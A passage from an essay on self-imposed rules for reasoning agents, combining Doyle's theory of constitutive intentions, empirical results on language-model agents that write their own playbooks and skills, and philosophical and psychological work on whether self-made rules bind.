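Defaults also save memory. Suppose a concept has ten typical properties, one individual has all ten, and ten others each lack a different one. With defaults, describing these individuals takes 21 statements: 11 to assign them to the concept and 10 to state the exceptions. By Doyle's count, it would take 101 ordinary logical statements.

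Some shortcuts have a known risk of error. A probabilistic algorithm, for example, gives the right answer more than half the time, and repeating it can make the answer as certain as the user likes. Most rules of thumb in artificial intelligence have no such guarantee. Doyle concedes that they might "actually hurt more than they help", but thinks an agent might as well use them if they take little effort to make and their errors are easy to correct. A standing rule's errors may be hard to correct, because the rule keeps producing answers that nobody re-examines.

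### How fewer options can help

Restricting an ideal agent cannot improve its choices, because it already takes the best option available. Removing options either leaves that one in place or forces the agent to take something worse. Doyle acknowledged in 1989 that a constitution can make an agent less rational in this way, since the agent must choose its next state from those the constitution allows. More computing power would not remove this limitation.

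His case for restrictions rests on the difference between what is rational in the short run and in the long run. Working out the long-term consequences of every step takes a lot of effort, so a limited reasoner often judges its options by their immediate effects. A rule can exclude options that look best in the near term but turn out badly, so the agent doesn't have to work out again why they are bad.

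Doyle's example is Ulysses, which he takes from the philosopher Jon Elster. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors irresistibly to their deaths. He knew the song would make him try to reach them, so he had himself bound to the mast. The ropes removed a fatal option that he expected to choose. They were not a constitutive intention, because he could not drop them, and whether an agent would keep a rule it could drop is a separate question.

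Another invented example shows when the argument works. An agent has 100 opportunities to reopen a question it has settled. Reopening it always looks attractive, but loses 10 units in each of 90 cases and gains 30 units in each of the other 10. Leaving it settled gains and loses nothing.

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Reopen the question every time | −600 |
| Judge each case correctly, at no cost | +300 |
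| Judge each case correctly, at a cost of 4 units each | −100 |
| Follow a rule never to reopen it | 0 |

The rule gives up the 300 units that an ideal reasoner would gain, but it is the best policy for an agent that loses 4 units by judging each case. If the agent lost only 2 units per case, it would gain 100 by doing without the rule. Doyle's claim that restrictions can help is therefore compatible with his admission that they can hurt. Whether a restriction helps or hurts depends on how much the agent loses by judging well, which can change as it becomes more capable.

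Extra thinking doesn't reliably improve a decision. Doyle points out that a chess program that looks further ahead may abandon the ideal move. So a rule that cuts reasoning short doesn't always make the result worse, although this doesn't show that the rule stops reasoning at a good point.

### When checking a rule costs more than it saves

The calculations so far assume that checking whether a rule applies takes little or no time. Steven Minton's work on what became known as the utility problem, beginning in 1988, showed that this can be a serious mistake. He studied programs that learn control rules, which guide a problem solver's choice of what to try next, and found that checking such rules can take more time than they save.

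Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check, applies at one step in 50, and saves 80 milliseconds when it does. It saves an average of 1.6 milliseconds per step, so it slows the program by 0.4 milliseconds per step, even if it is correct every time it applies. Adding more rules of this kind would slow the program further, since it has to check all of them whether or not any applies.

This is an efficiency reason to keep the conditions of automatic rules as easy to check as those of simple reasons. Doyle saw a related problem with storing the same knowledge in several forms. Each extra form gives a program more ways to find a solution, but also more ways to search without finding one, and the second effect may be larger.

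### Rules that language-model agents write for themselves

Agents built on language models now write standing instructions for their own later work. Software places this text in the model's input at the start of a task, or the agent can open it when needed. These instructions are weaker than constitutive intentions because nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. But they still show whether writing its own rules makes an agent more successful at its tasks. Task success doesn't measure whether the agent's goals drift as the rules accumulate.

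*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gains, from a system called ACE. ACE leaves the language model's weights unchanged and keeps a "playbook" of short entries, such as strategies, facts about a domain and common mistakes. The same model attempts tasks, draws lessons from the attempts, and turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary software then merges these into the playbook, and counters record how often each entry has helped or harmed.

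Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles so that the lessons could not come from a stronger model. They tested the system on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate applications such as email, and on two financial tests. Formula requires calculations from financial data, and FiNER requires labelling items in financial documents with one of 139 types. The table gives percentage scores for runs in which the system built its playbook from training tasks before the test.

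| Test | Without a playbook | ACE, given correct answers in training | ACE, not given them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

On AppWorld, giving the model worked examples instead raised its score only to 46.0, and GEPA, a leading prompt-optimisation method, reached 46.4. ACE also needed fewer trial runs than GEPA, 357 against 1,434. In another comparison, where the system kept learning during the test, ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-keeping method, scored 51.9. ACE had the advantage of a playbook built on the training tasks, but it still scored 56.1 without one.

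The gain depends on whether the agent can tell when it was right. On AppWorld, it can learn this partly from whether its code runs or fails, even without the correct answers. It gets much less feedback when labelling financial documents, and there the gain almost disappeared. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without correct answers, it scored 67.3, compared with 70.7 for the model with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals that make the notes less reliable. In the terms used above, the agent could not estimate q, the rate at which its rules were wrong, and kept applying them.

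An agent can also damage good rules by revising them. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had the model rewrite all its notes at each step. At step 60 on AppWorld, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. ACE avoids this by adding and editing entries individually.

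Agents do worse when they write their instructions before trying the work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", folders of instructions that sometimes include scripts and reference material, on 87 tasks in fields from natural science to finance. In one condition, the agent first wrote its own skills and then solved the task using only those. Each figure below is the change in percentage points from the same agent's success rate with no skills.

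| Agent | Skills it wrote itself | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Li and colleagues examined the run records and found three causes. Sometimes the agent never discovered the skills it had written. Sometimes it wrote skills instead of working on the task. And when it did use its skills, some were wrong but stated with confidence. The first two are drawbacks of having rules at all, and could affect an agent even if every rule it wrote were correct.

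Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, got a result closer to Minton's. Many software projects include a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, and several agents have a command for writing one. They tested four agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. With model-written files, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. Neither change was statistically significant, but cost rose by 20% and 23%.

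The agents generally followed the files, so disobedience does not explain the result. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With the files, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. But they did not reach the relevant code sooner, and GPT-5.2 generated 14% to 22% more text while reasoning. In Minton's programs the problem was the work of checking whether a rule applied, whereas here much of the extra work seems to come from following instructions that did not improve the outcome.

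The evidence on whether rules save effort is mixed, and a rule saves nothing if it supplies something the agent was not missing. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced both running time and the amount of text that agents produced. Its own experiment compared no file, a file that was always present, and notes that the agent could look up as needed, and found no benefit from either form of guidance. The agents failed because they could not implement the solution, and knowing more about the project did not change that.

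Experience helps an agent write rules for tasks it has already met, but much less for new ones. In *SkillEvolBench*, Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents three practice tasks of the same kind and let them write and revise skills as they worked. They then froze the skills and set three harder tasks of that kind: one in a different setting, one with a tempting shortcut that did not work, and one that required combining several skills. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 38.9% of the practice tasks without skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with its final skills. On the harder tasks, the same skills lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%.

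Averaged over ten models, agents that revised their skills only after failures had a success rate on the harder tasks 2.56 percentage points lower than agents with no skills. Revising after every attempt raised the rate by 0.44 points, but each model attempted 90 of the harder tasks, so that gain is less than half a task per model and could easily be chance. Agents did better when Lei and colleagues gave them condensed records of their earlier attempts instead of rules, succeeding on 37.6% of the harder tasks, compared with about 34.7% with neither records nor skills. Lei and colleagues conclude that agents lose useful detail when they turn experience into rules.

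Writing more did not solve this. When Lei and colleagues required agents to add a script, reference file or other resource at every revision, the libraries grew, but average success on the harder tasks was 1.11 points lower than with no skills. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the largest libraries, and its success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%. Length is not always a drawback, though, as ACE's gains came from long playbooks. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that 91.8% of the input could be reused from a cache, which cut the bill for input by 82.6%. Caching makes a long list of rules cheaper to read, but it does not reduce the harm from following bad ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that improves its method of writing notes as well as the notes. It reports better performance with fewer tokens, and higher training accuracy than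 ACE from 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

*SkillGen* (2026) takes another approach, which is to verify machine-written skills. In 80 comparisons across models and tests on tasks held back from training, its skills improved the result in 50, made no difference in 25 and made it worse in 5. The gains were largest on tasks with many steps, and the method helped models most when they could already carry out a learned procedure but still had room to improve.

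## What keeps a self-imposed rule in force when the agent could drop it

Under Doyle's definition, an agent may abandon a constitutive intention at any step, but the rule saves effort only while the agent keeps it. The earlier rule against reopening a settled question, for example, achieves nothing if the agent drops it whenever reopening looks attractive. Ropes physically restrained Ulysses, but an agent that relies on a rule alone needs some reason, habit or motive for keeping it.

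### The self-release objection

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound. His example was a sovereign, who can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign is not subject to the laws even before he repeals them, because "he is free, that can be free when he will".

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used a similar idea to argue that nobody has duties to themselves. His argument has three premises:

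- Whenever one person owes another a duty, the second person holds a right against the first.
- Whoever holds such a right can give it up, which frees the other person from the duty.
- Nobody can release themselves from an obligation.

A woman with a duty to herself would have a right against herself, so she could release herself from the duty by giving up the right. This contradicts the last premise, that no one can release herself from a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of a debt. Someone who owes a friend $5 has to pay unless the friend waives the debt, but someone who owed themselves $5 could waive it whenever they liked. Singer thought that people who say "I promised myself" are only expressing their determination.

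Singer was writing about moral duties, and a rule an agent sets for its own reasoning need not be a moral duty. A researcher who drops her rule of accepting refereed results by default wrongs nobody. But Hobbes's reasoning requires only that whoever makes a rule can repeal it, so it applies to every constitutive intention.

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that a sovereign isn't bound by a law he can repeal. G. A. Cohen (1996), in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law*, noticed that *Leviathan* also argues the opposite, that if you will a law, you contradict your own will by denying that it binds you. Both arguments start from the premise that you made the law, so at least one of them is invalid. Cohen faults the argument from repeal. Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* explains that, for Cohen, Hobbes confuses being able to repeal a law with having repealed it. The law binds the sovereign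 until he repeals it, although he can hardly complain about it in the meantime. Muñoz compares this to a door that is locked but would unlock if anyone tried to go through it.

Muñoz also tests Hobbes's dictum as a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. With ◊ for "it is permissible that", the dictum becomes

◊◊p → ◊p.

In words, if it is permissible to make p permissible, then p is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a law that forbids birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exemption. There are three possible situations:

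| Situation | Petition? | Cake? | Situation permitted by the law as it stands there |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | No | No | w2 |
| w2 | Yes | No | w3 |
| w3 | Yes | Yes | |

(The table omits permissions that do not affect the result, such as staying put.) In w1 it is permissible to bring about w2, where baking is permissible. But the law in w1 does not permit w3, so baking is not yet permissible in w1. The formula fails because two permitted steps in a row can end somewhere that was not permitted at the start.

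Doyle's definition of a satisfying state agrees with Cohen's view. As long as the rule r is in its state, an agent that believes a refereed paper reports a result and knows of no failed replication must accept the result, even if it could easily remove r.

This reply has an unwelcome consequence, which Muñoz accepts. If the sovereign wants free sandwiches from the bakery, he can decree that sovereigns eat for free. The law against theft therefore gives him no reason to pay, only a reason not to take the sandwiches without changing the law first. Muñoz argues that a consideration can be a reason against an act only if it keeps its force when the agent decides to do the act. A duty that you can waive at will fails this test, because deciding to act against it amounts to waiving it. Duties to very accommodating people are similar. If you promised a friend a lift from the airport and know she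 would happily release you, the promise gives you a reason to ring her before staying at home, but no reason to drive.

If a rule is about states, an agent that doesn't want to accept the result can drop the rule in the same step that would otherwise have required acceptance. The agent never breaks the rule, because it drops the rule whenever it would otherwise violate it. A rule about changes is slightly stronger, because the agent has to comply once more in the step that drops it. That one-step delay may be enough to outlast a brief temptation.

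One could also make it harder for agents to release themselves from a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kanygina proposes that people release themselves from a duty only when they decide autonomously. In her example, Linda, who has diabetes, asks herself what harm a piece or two of cake could do. She knows the risks but decides frivolously, so on Kanygina's view she has not released herself and her later guilt is appropriate. Paul Schofield goes further and argues that we can't now waive duties not to harm ourselves in the future, because we do not yet occupy the point of view of the person who will suffer the harm. Muñoz objects that this would make it wrong to have troublesome wisdom teeth removed, since the patient accepts future discomfort for the sake of a greater future benefit.

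Kanygina's proposal is more promising for rules of thought. An agent could require itself to repeal a rule only after careful deliberation, or only when not tired. However, this requirement would itself be a self-imposed rule, so the agent could drop it too unless something protected it.

### Whether adopting a rule creates a reason to follow it

Perhaps adopting a rule gives the agent a new reason, which it would be ignoring if it dropped the rule without good cause. The standard objection is that this makes reasons too easy to create. Bruno Verbeek, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, quotes John Broome's version. Suppose you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention is a reason, the balance of reasons now favours the act, so you ought to do it merely because you decided to. But someone who plans to poison his rich uncle for the inheritance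 does not gain a reason to do so by planning it. Broome calls this the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Michael Bratman, who raised it in 1987.

The objection applies equally to rules about belief. Adopting the rule "believe any report that flatters me" gives an agent no evidence for those reports and no reason to believe them.

Yet intentions do seem to make some difference. In Verbeek's example, a man decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. He may have had a good excuse or new information. But he has gone wrong in some way if he knew all along that the colleague was too ill to answer, if he never made sure he would have a phone, or if he kept reopening the question without learning anything new. An account of rules should explain these failings without implying that the poisoner has a reason to poison.

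Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny hold a "myth theory", on which intentions create no reasons. The man has reason to phone only if he had some reason to do so before he formed the intention. Likewise, a rule is supported only by its advantages and disadvantages, and adopting it adds nothing. This theory easily handles the case of the poisoner, but it makes it harder to see why choosing between equally good options should matter. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, describes two people who have agreed to meet in a museum's restaurant if they lose each other. The reception desk would have been just as good a meeting place, but after the agreement it would be a mistake to go there.

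Others distinguish reasons from requirements of rationality, which concern how an agent's attitudes fit together. On a common version of this view, a poisoner who knows that he needs arsenic must either intend to get some or give up his plan. Giving up the plan satisfies the requirement, and every other consideration favors it. Doyle's condition on legal states has the same structure. A bad rule never obliges the agent to follow it, since the agent can always drop the rule instead.

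Bratman (2009), in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its intentions consistent and to take the means to its ends, because an agent that does so governs itself. He also answers Kieran Setiya's worry about intentions that the agent cannot modify. If there is a reason to "follow the rule or drop it" and the agent cannot drop it, then the agent seems to have a reason to follow even a terrible rule. On this view, the freedom to drop a rule, which made Hobbes doubt whether self-imposed laws bind, also keeps a bad rule from becoming a good one just because the agent adopted it.

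Verbeek defends what he calls the authority view, that people often create reasons by forming intentions. He thinks the bootstrapping objection is less damaging than most philosophers suppose. An account of this kind still has to say which intentions do not create reasons, and the poisoner's should be among them.

A decision may also work by removing the alternatives. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that a person who wants to be sure of not answering the door could handcuff herself to the stove "all in her head", making it impossible by sheer resolve for her to answer. Mintoff replies that an inability like this isn't an intention. The handcuffed woman may want above all to open the door and struggle to reach it. She cannot reconsider, and she does not work out how to stay put, as someone with that intention would. He also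 considers a variant in which she forms an ordinary intention that she then cannot revoke, for example because it stops her from thinking about the reasons against it.

A law of thought falls between these cases. The agent is built to comply automatically as long as it has the rule, so it needs no further reason to comply on each occasion. But it can still revoke the rule. The question of what reasons it has therefore arises only when it considers whether to keep the rule.

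### Keeping a rule by not reopening it

Most of the time an agent keeps a rule because it doesn't consider whether to drop it. This idea is central to Bratman's account of planning. People have limited time, information and ability to process it, so they settle some matters in advance and reason from those decisions. This works only if intentions are stable, meaning that the agent is disposed to keep them without reconsidering, though new information can prompt a second look.

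Bratman extended the account to standing commitments in *Intention and Personal Policies* (1989). Someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt does not decide on each drive whether to wear one, but may make an exception in an emergency without giving up the policy. A rule such as r, by contrast, must include any exceptions, because an agent that has the rule always follows it.

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman turned to policies about one's own deliberation. These self-governing policies settle which desires a person will treat as reasons. For instance, a scientist judging a replication of her own work might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to have been right, though she may still have the wish. Bratman argues that such a policy reflects where she stands, while a passing wish does not, because the policy helps connect her thinking at different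 times into the life of one agent. These policies are perhaps the closest thing in the philosophy of action to Doyle's laws of thought, although people follow them much less reliably.

Stability explains why rules survive when agents have little reason to reconsider them, but temptation prompts people to reconsider. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton calls an intention a resolution if the agent forms it partly to withstand contrary inclinations that it expects to have later. On his account, weakness of will is revising a resolution too readily, which need not involve acting against one's judgement at the time. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so someone who reconsiders a resolution may sincerely conclude that today is an exception.

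Verbeek gives the example of a man who inherits a cellar of fine wine just before his doctor tells him that he'll be dead within a year if he goes on drinking. He resolves to stop. That evening he looks at a bottle and reasons, correctly, that drinking one more would make almost no difference to his health. The same reasoning is just as good every evening until the cellar is empty. Reasoning more carefully about each bottle would not help him, so he does better not to consider whether to drink it.

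Refusing ever to reconsider would be as bad. If the doctor calls to say that she mixed up the test results, the man should think again. But it is hard to tell the doctor's call from a tempting thought about one more bottle without going through all the reasons again. An artificial agent could use a simple check, such as "reconsider only if a new medical report has arrived", though any such check would sometimes miss a good reason to reconsider.

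Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) offers a way to describe how a rule affects other considerations. We weigh an ordinary reason against an act against the reasons for it, and act on the stronger side. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are. In Raz's example, a friend presents Ann with an investment late in the evening, after a long day, and she declines to decide that night because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her present view of the investment's merits, rather than a reason against the investment itself.

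When the agent applies r, the refereed-paper rule, only the paper and the failed replication matter. The rule excludes, in this sense, everything else, including the author's fame and the elegance of the result. This exclusion saves effort and also makes the rule somewhat resistant to argument.

As a reply to Hobbes, this has two gaps. First, Raz rejects the idea that intentions are reasons in themselves, so the exclusion has to rest on a good case for having the rule, such as Ann's tiredness. Second, an agent that excludes a consideration when applying a rule may still weigh it when deciding whether to keep the rule. The agent that must ignore the author's fame under r can still drop r because the author is famous, unless it also excludes fame as a reason for doing so.

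### Self-legislation as a condition of agency

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard gives self-imposed law a more fundamental role. She starts from people's ability to notice and question their own impulses. An animal simply pursues what it wants, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While she is asking, the desire doesn't settle what she does. To answer, she needs a principle for deciding which desires count.

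Korsgaard then follows Immanuel Kant in arguing that a free will has to give itself a law. A principle imposed from outside would make the will unfree, and without any principle it would have no reasons. She identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, which is to act only on a principle that you could will to be a law. When people deliberate, it seems to them that something over and above their desires chooses which desire to act on, and the principle behind that choice expresses who they are. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, summarizes the later development of this view as the thesis that the function of action is self-constitution, meaning that agents make themselves into agents by acting.

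If Korsgaard is right, Hobbes's objection is limited, because you can repeal any particular law you have given yourself but can't repeal all of them and still act for reasons. Even a reflective person who always follows the desire of the moment treats each desire as a reason, and so has committed herself to the principle that the desire of the moment is a reason.

The same example shows that the argument gives an agent little reason to keep any particular rule. Korsgaard says explicitly that the law only has to be a law, and that nothing determines its content. "Follow the desire of the moment" qualifies, and so does a principle of serving one's own interests over a lifetime. She reaches morality only through a further step, in which the agent thinks of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings. An agent could therefore replace r with a different rule and remain as much an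 agent as before. In Doyle's terms, her argument is better suited to the fixed part of a constitution than to the rules an agent adopts and abandons.

Critics have questioned even the general claim. O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that if Korsgaard makes self-legislation the ultimate source of practical authority, it becomes arbitrary, because she cannot adequately justify the resources agents use to assess their own identities. Berdini examines disorders of agency and cases in which other people displace a person's agency, and concludes that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient to account for agency in these cases. If so, a being might act without fully governing itself by its own law.

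### What the agent loses by a lapse

Whether or not a rule supplies reasons, people usually feel bound by their intentions. O'Brien, in *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, asks why. On a busy day, someone thinks "I must make that call" without reviewing the reasons for it, so awareness of those reasons doesn't explain the feeling. Trust in one's earlier judgement doesn't explain it either, because a man who has decided to go to the pub at lunchtime, while believing that he shouldn't, may still think that he must stop at a cash machine on the way. O'Brien also rejects explanations that rely on the value of coordination or self-trust, because a simple planner could have intentions without ever having thought about either.

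O'Brien's own answer is that forming an intention makes people see themselves as open to criticism depending on whether they carry it out. She imagines two women who both intend to read *War and Peace* by the end of the year and both watch television instead. One reproaches herself and cancels her streaming subscriptions. The other feels no inclination to reproach herself and does nothing to make up for it. O'Brien's view is meant to explain the hold that intentions have on the first woman. It describes how that hold feels but leaves open whether she is right to feel it. The feeling could also weaken as a person's lapses accumulated.

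The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), identifies a different cost of a lapse, which is what it suggests about future choices. His starting point is that people and animals tend to discount delayed rewards steeply at first and more gradually later. A simple formula with this shape is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Suppose an agent values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and it can have 55 units now or 100 tomorrow. It takes the 55, because the 100 are worth only 100/2 = 50 to it now. Five days earlier it would have preferred to wait, because the values were then 55/6 ≈ 9.2 and 100/7 ≈ 14.3. Its preference reverses only about five hours before the smaller reward becomes available. If it resolves in advance to wait, it will want to break that resolution in the last few hours.

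Now suppose that it faces the same choice today, in five days and in ten days, and that it decides all three together:

| Choice | Smaller reward each time | Larger reward each time |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 55/1 = 55.0 | 100/2 = 50.0 |
| In 5 days | 55/6 = 9.2 | 100/7 = 14.3 |
| In 10 days | 55/11 = 5.0 | 100/12 = 8.3 |
| Total | 69.2 | 72.6 |

The agent now prefers the larger rewards, although the only change is that it treats the choices as one. Ainslie calls a rule that groups choices like this a personal rule. The effect depends on how value falls with delay. If each day's delay reduced value by the same proportion, the later pairs would be scaled-down copies of today's pair, and bundling them could not reverse the preference.

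Bundling's weak point is that the agent can make an exception. By today's values, the agent's best plan is to take 55 now and the larger rewards on later occasions, for a total of 55 + 14.3 + 8.3 = 77.6. A drinker reasons this way when he thinks one more bottle won't hurt. Bundling works only if the agent believes that today's choice affects the later ones.

By waiting today, the agent gives up 5 units of present value. Waiting on both later occasions is worth about 8.5 units more than taking the smaller reward each time. If the agent expects to wait on both of those occasions or on neither, resisting today is worthwhile only if it believes a lapse would lower the chance of waiting later by more than 5/8.5, or about 59 percentage points. This condition is hard to meet with only three choices. It would be easier to meet in a longer series, which may be why rules about daily choices seem worth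 defending.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain why a lapse might affect later choices. In their economic model, people do not know exactly how much willpower they have, and they remember what they did better than how strong the temptation was, so they infer their willpower from their conduct. A lapse therefore lowers a person's estimate of her own willpower. If she comes to believe that she will give in tomorrow, she has less to gain from resisting today, so she is more likely to give in again. The fear of damaging her reputation with herself can keep her to a rule that nobody else enforces.

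This answers Hobbes in a way that the purely philosophical replies do not. The agent remains free to drop its rule, but if it does, it loses confidence in every other rule that depends on its willpower. But the mechanism relies on imperfect memory, so an agent with a complete and trustworthy record of its past motives would learn less from its lapses. People can also weaken the deterrent by forgetting their lapses or finding excuses for them to protect their self-image.

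The same fear can make people too strict. Bénabou and Tirole warn that someone who dreads setting a bad precedent may stick to a rule even where an exception would clearly be better, and they connect this with miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. An agent that sees every exception as weakness no longer checks whether the rule's benefits outweigh the harm from its errors, which was the previous section's test for keeping a rule.

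### Evidence from if-then plans

Psychologists have extensively tested one kind of self-imposed rule, which Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. It has the form "if situation S arises, I will do R". For example, someone who wants to take a vitamin every day might plan to take it after breakfast. Like a simple reason, the plan links an easily recognised condition to a fixed response. The theory is that the person then notices the situation more readily and responds with little further thought.

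Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 independent tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. Plans helped people get started and also helped them shield a goal they were already pursuing from distractions.

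*The When and How of Planning*, a later meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), found effects ranging from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66 across cognitive, emotional and behavioural outcomes. At the lower end, the average planner does better than only about 61% of people without a plan. The effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal.

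Most of these plans are environmental in Doyle's terms, because they concern outward behaviour such as exercising or taking medicine. Plans about thoughts come closer to constitutive intentions. Brandon Stewart and Keith Payne (2008) tested one in *Bringing Automatic Stereotyping Under Control*. Participants saw a Black or white face and immediately afterwards had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. In this task, people tend to mistake tools for guns more often after a Black face. Participants who planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a Black face showed less of this bias.

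Whether a plan is about thoughts or behaviour is a separate question from whether its outcome is cognitive or behavioural. A plan to take a pill after breakfast is about behaviour, but it can have the cognitive outcome of making someone quicker to notice that breakfast is over. Stewart and Payne's participants planned to think "safe", but the experimenters couldn't directly observe whether they did, and measured how they classified objects. An average over cognitive outcomes therefore does not measure how well people follow rules about their own minds.

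These studies also do not test the self-release objection very directly. The objection concerns someone who has come to want to drop a rule, but the participants usually want to reach the goal that the plan serves, and a plan can help them simply by keeping them from forgetting or missing an opportunity. Plans work better for highly motivated people, which suggests that much of a plan's force comes from the goal behind it. If so, an agent that lost interest in the goal would probably stop following the plan too. Selective publication of successful experiments may also have inflated the averages, as it can in any meta-analysis that draws heavily on published work.

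## Self-imposed rules compared with rules supplied by a culture or a designer

People have many rules of thought before they deliberately choose any. Doyle cites *Local Knowledge* (1983), by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, as evidence that these rules vary between cultures. In one essay, Geertz retells a conversation between the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard and a boy of the Azande, a people of central Africa. The boy had hurt his foot on a tree stump, and the wound had festered. He blamed witchcraft, but Evans-Pritchard told him he had just been careless. The boy answered that he had been looking out for stumps, as everyone there has to, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that cuts normally heal quickly, and this one had not.

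Evans-Pritchard and the boy agree on most of the facts, and both reason from them in an orderly way. But when ordinary precautions seem to have failed, Evans-Pritchard assumes that the boy did not really take them, while the boy assumes that somebody interfered. Probably neither chose his assumption.

Doyle's example of a social default is a dinner guest who treats "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, although it is literally a question about ability. Like the assumption about the car, this default saves effort, but it works only because speakers expect listeners to use it.

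### Where a rule comes from and how hard it is to change

Doyle divides an agent's rules into an initial endowment and later legislation, which is different from dividing them into supplied and self-imposed rules. A default that a designer builds into a program belongs to the endowment, and a resolution belongs to legislation. But a child who picks up the order of the weekdays acquires a rule later without choosing it, so "legislation" suggests more of a decision than the child made.

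A later chapter of Doyle's 1988 report extends the theory to groups. He uses "body" for anything from a mental faculty to a corporation or a society. A body can have intentions about its members, but the members are, strictly speaking, part of its environment, so they may not comply. Doyle says that a member that does not comply is in an illegal state with respect to the body.

A laboratory may intend its researchers to follow r, the rule "given a refereed paper, and without a failed replication, accept the result". One researcher has read the paper, knows of no failed replication and draws no conclusion. If she has not adopted r, it is only a demand on her, and her state is illegal under the laboratory's rules but legal under her own. If she has adopted r, it is a law of her thought, so she can't be in that state.

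Doyle also lets one body's laws determine which intentions are constitutive for another. A designer has this power over a program, but the laboratory can only instruct, train, reward or punish the researcher.

Doyle says that constitutions, charters, laws and regulations have much the same general effect and differ mainly in who makes them and how hard they are to change. He mentions the difficulty both for the body subject to the rule and for the rule's source. The head of the laboratory can change r with an email, but the researcher cannot change it for the laboratory. With a self-imposed rule, the source and the subject are the same agent, so there is only one difficulty to measure, and the self-release objection depends on this.

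Rules from different sources also differ in how people detect and respond to breaches:

| Kind of rule | Author | Who can amend it | Who notices a breach | What follows a breach | Does it depend on others complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive intention that an agent adopted | The agent | The agent | Nobody, because no state can contain the rule and break it | Does not arise | No |
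| Personal resolution | The person | The person | Often only the person | Guilt, or less trust in oneself | No |
| Social norm | Usually no single author | Nobody alone | Other members of the group | Disapproval or punishment | Yes |
| Employer's regulation | The employer | The employer | Supervisors and colleagues | A warning or dismissal | Not usually |
| Condition built into a program | The designer | The designer | The designer, if the program malfunctions | Repair | No |
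| Written principles used to train a language model | The developer | The developer | Testers and users | Correction or retraining | No |

The entry for social norms follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Someone can therefore know a norm, have no objection to it, and still ignore it because nobody else complies. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested these two conditions in 2009 by asking people to divide money with a stranger. When participants believed that others did one thing but approved of another, they followed what they believed others did.

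A rule for thinking can be conditional in this way. The researcher may accept refereed results because her colleagues do and would find her difficult if she did not. If they became more sceptical, she probably would too. However, her colleagues can observe only what she says and does, so she could cite a result in her papers while privately doubting it. A social norm therefore constrains belief less than it constrains conduct, whereas a law of thought applies to belief directly.

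### The private-rule objection

A rule that only its follower can check raises a further difficulty, which Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist has only his own impression to go on when he judges whether today's sensation is the same kind as the earlier ones, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and there is no point in talking about being right. Checking a memory against itself would be like buying several copies of a newspaper to confirm a story in it. Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because then thinking that one was following it would be the same as following it.

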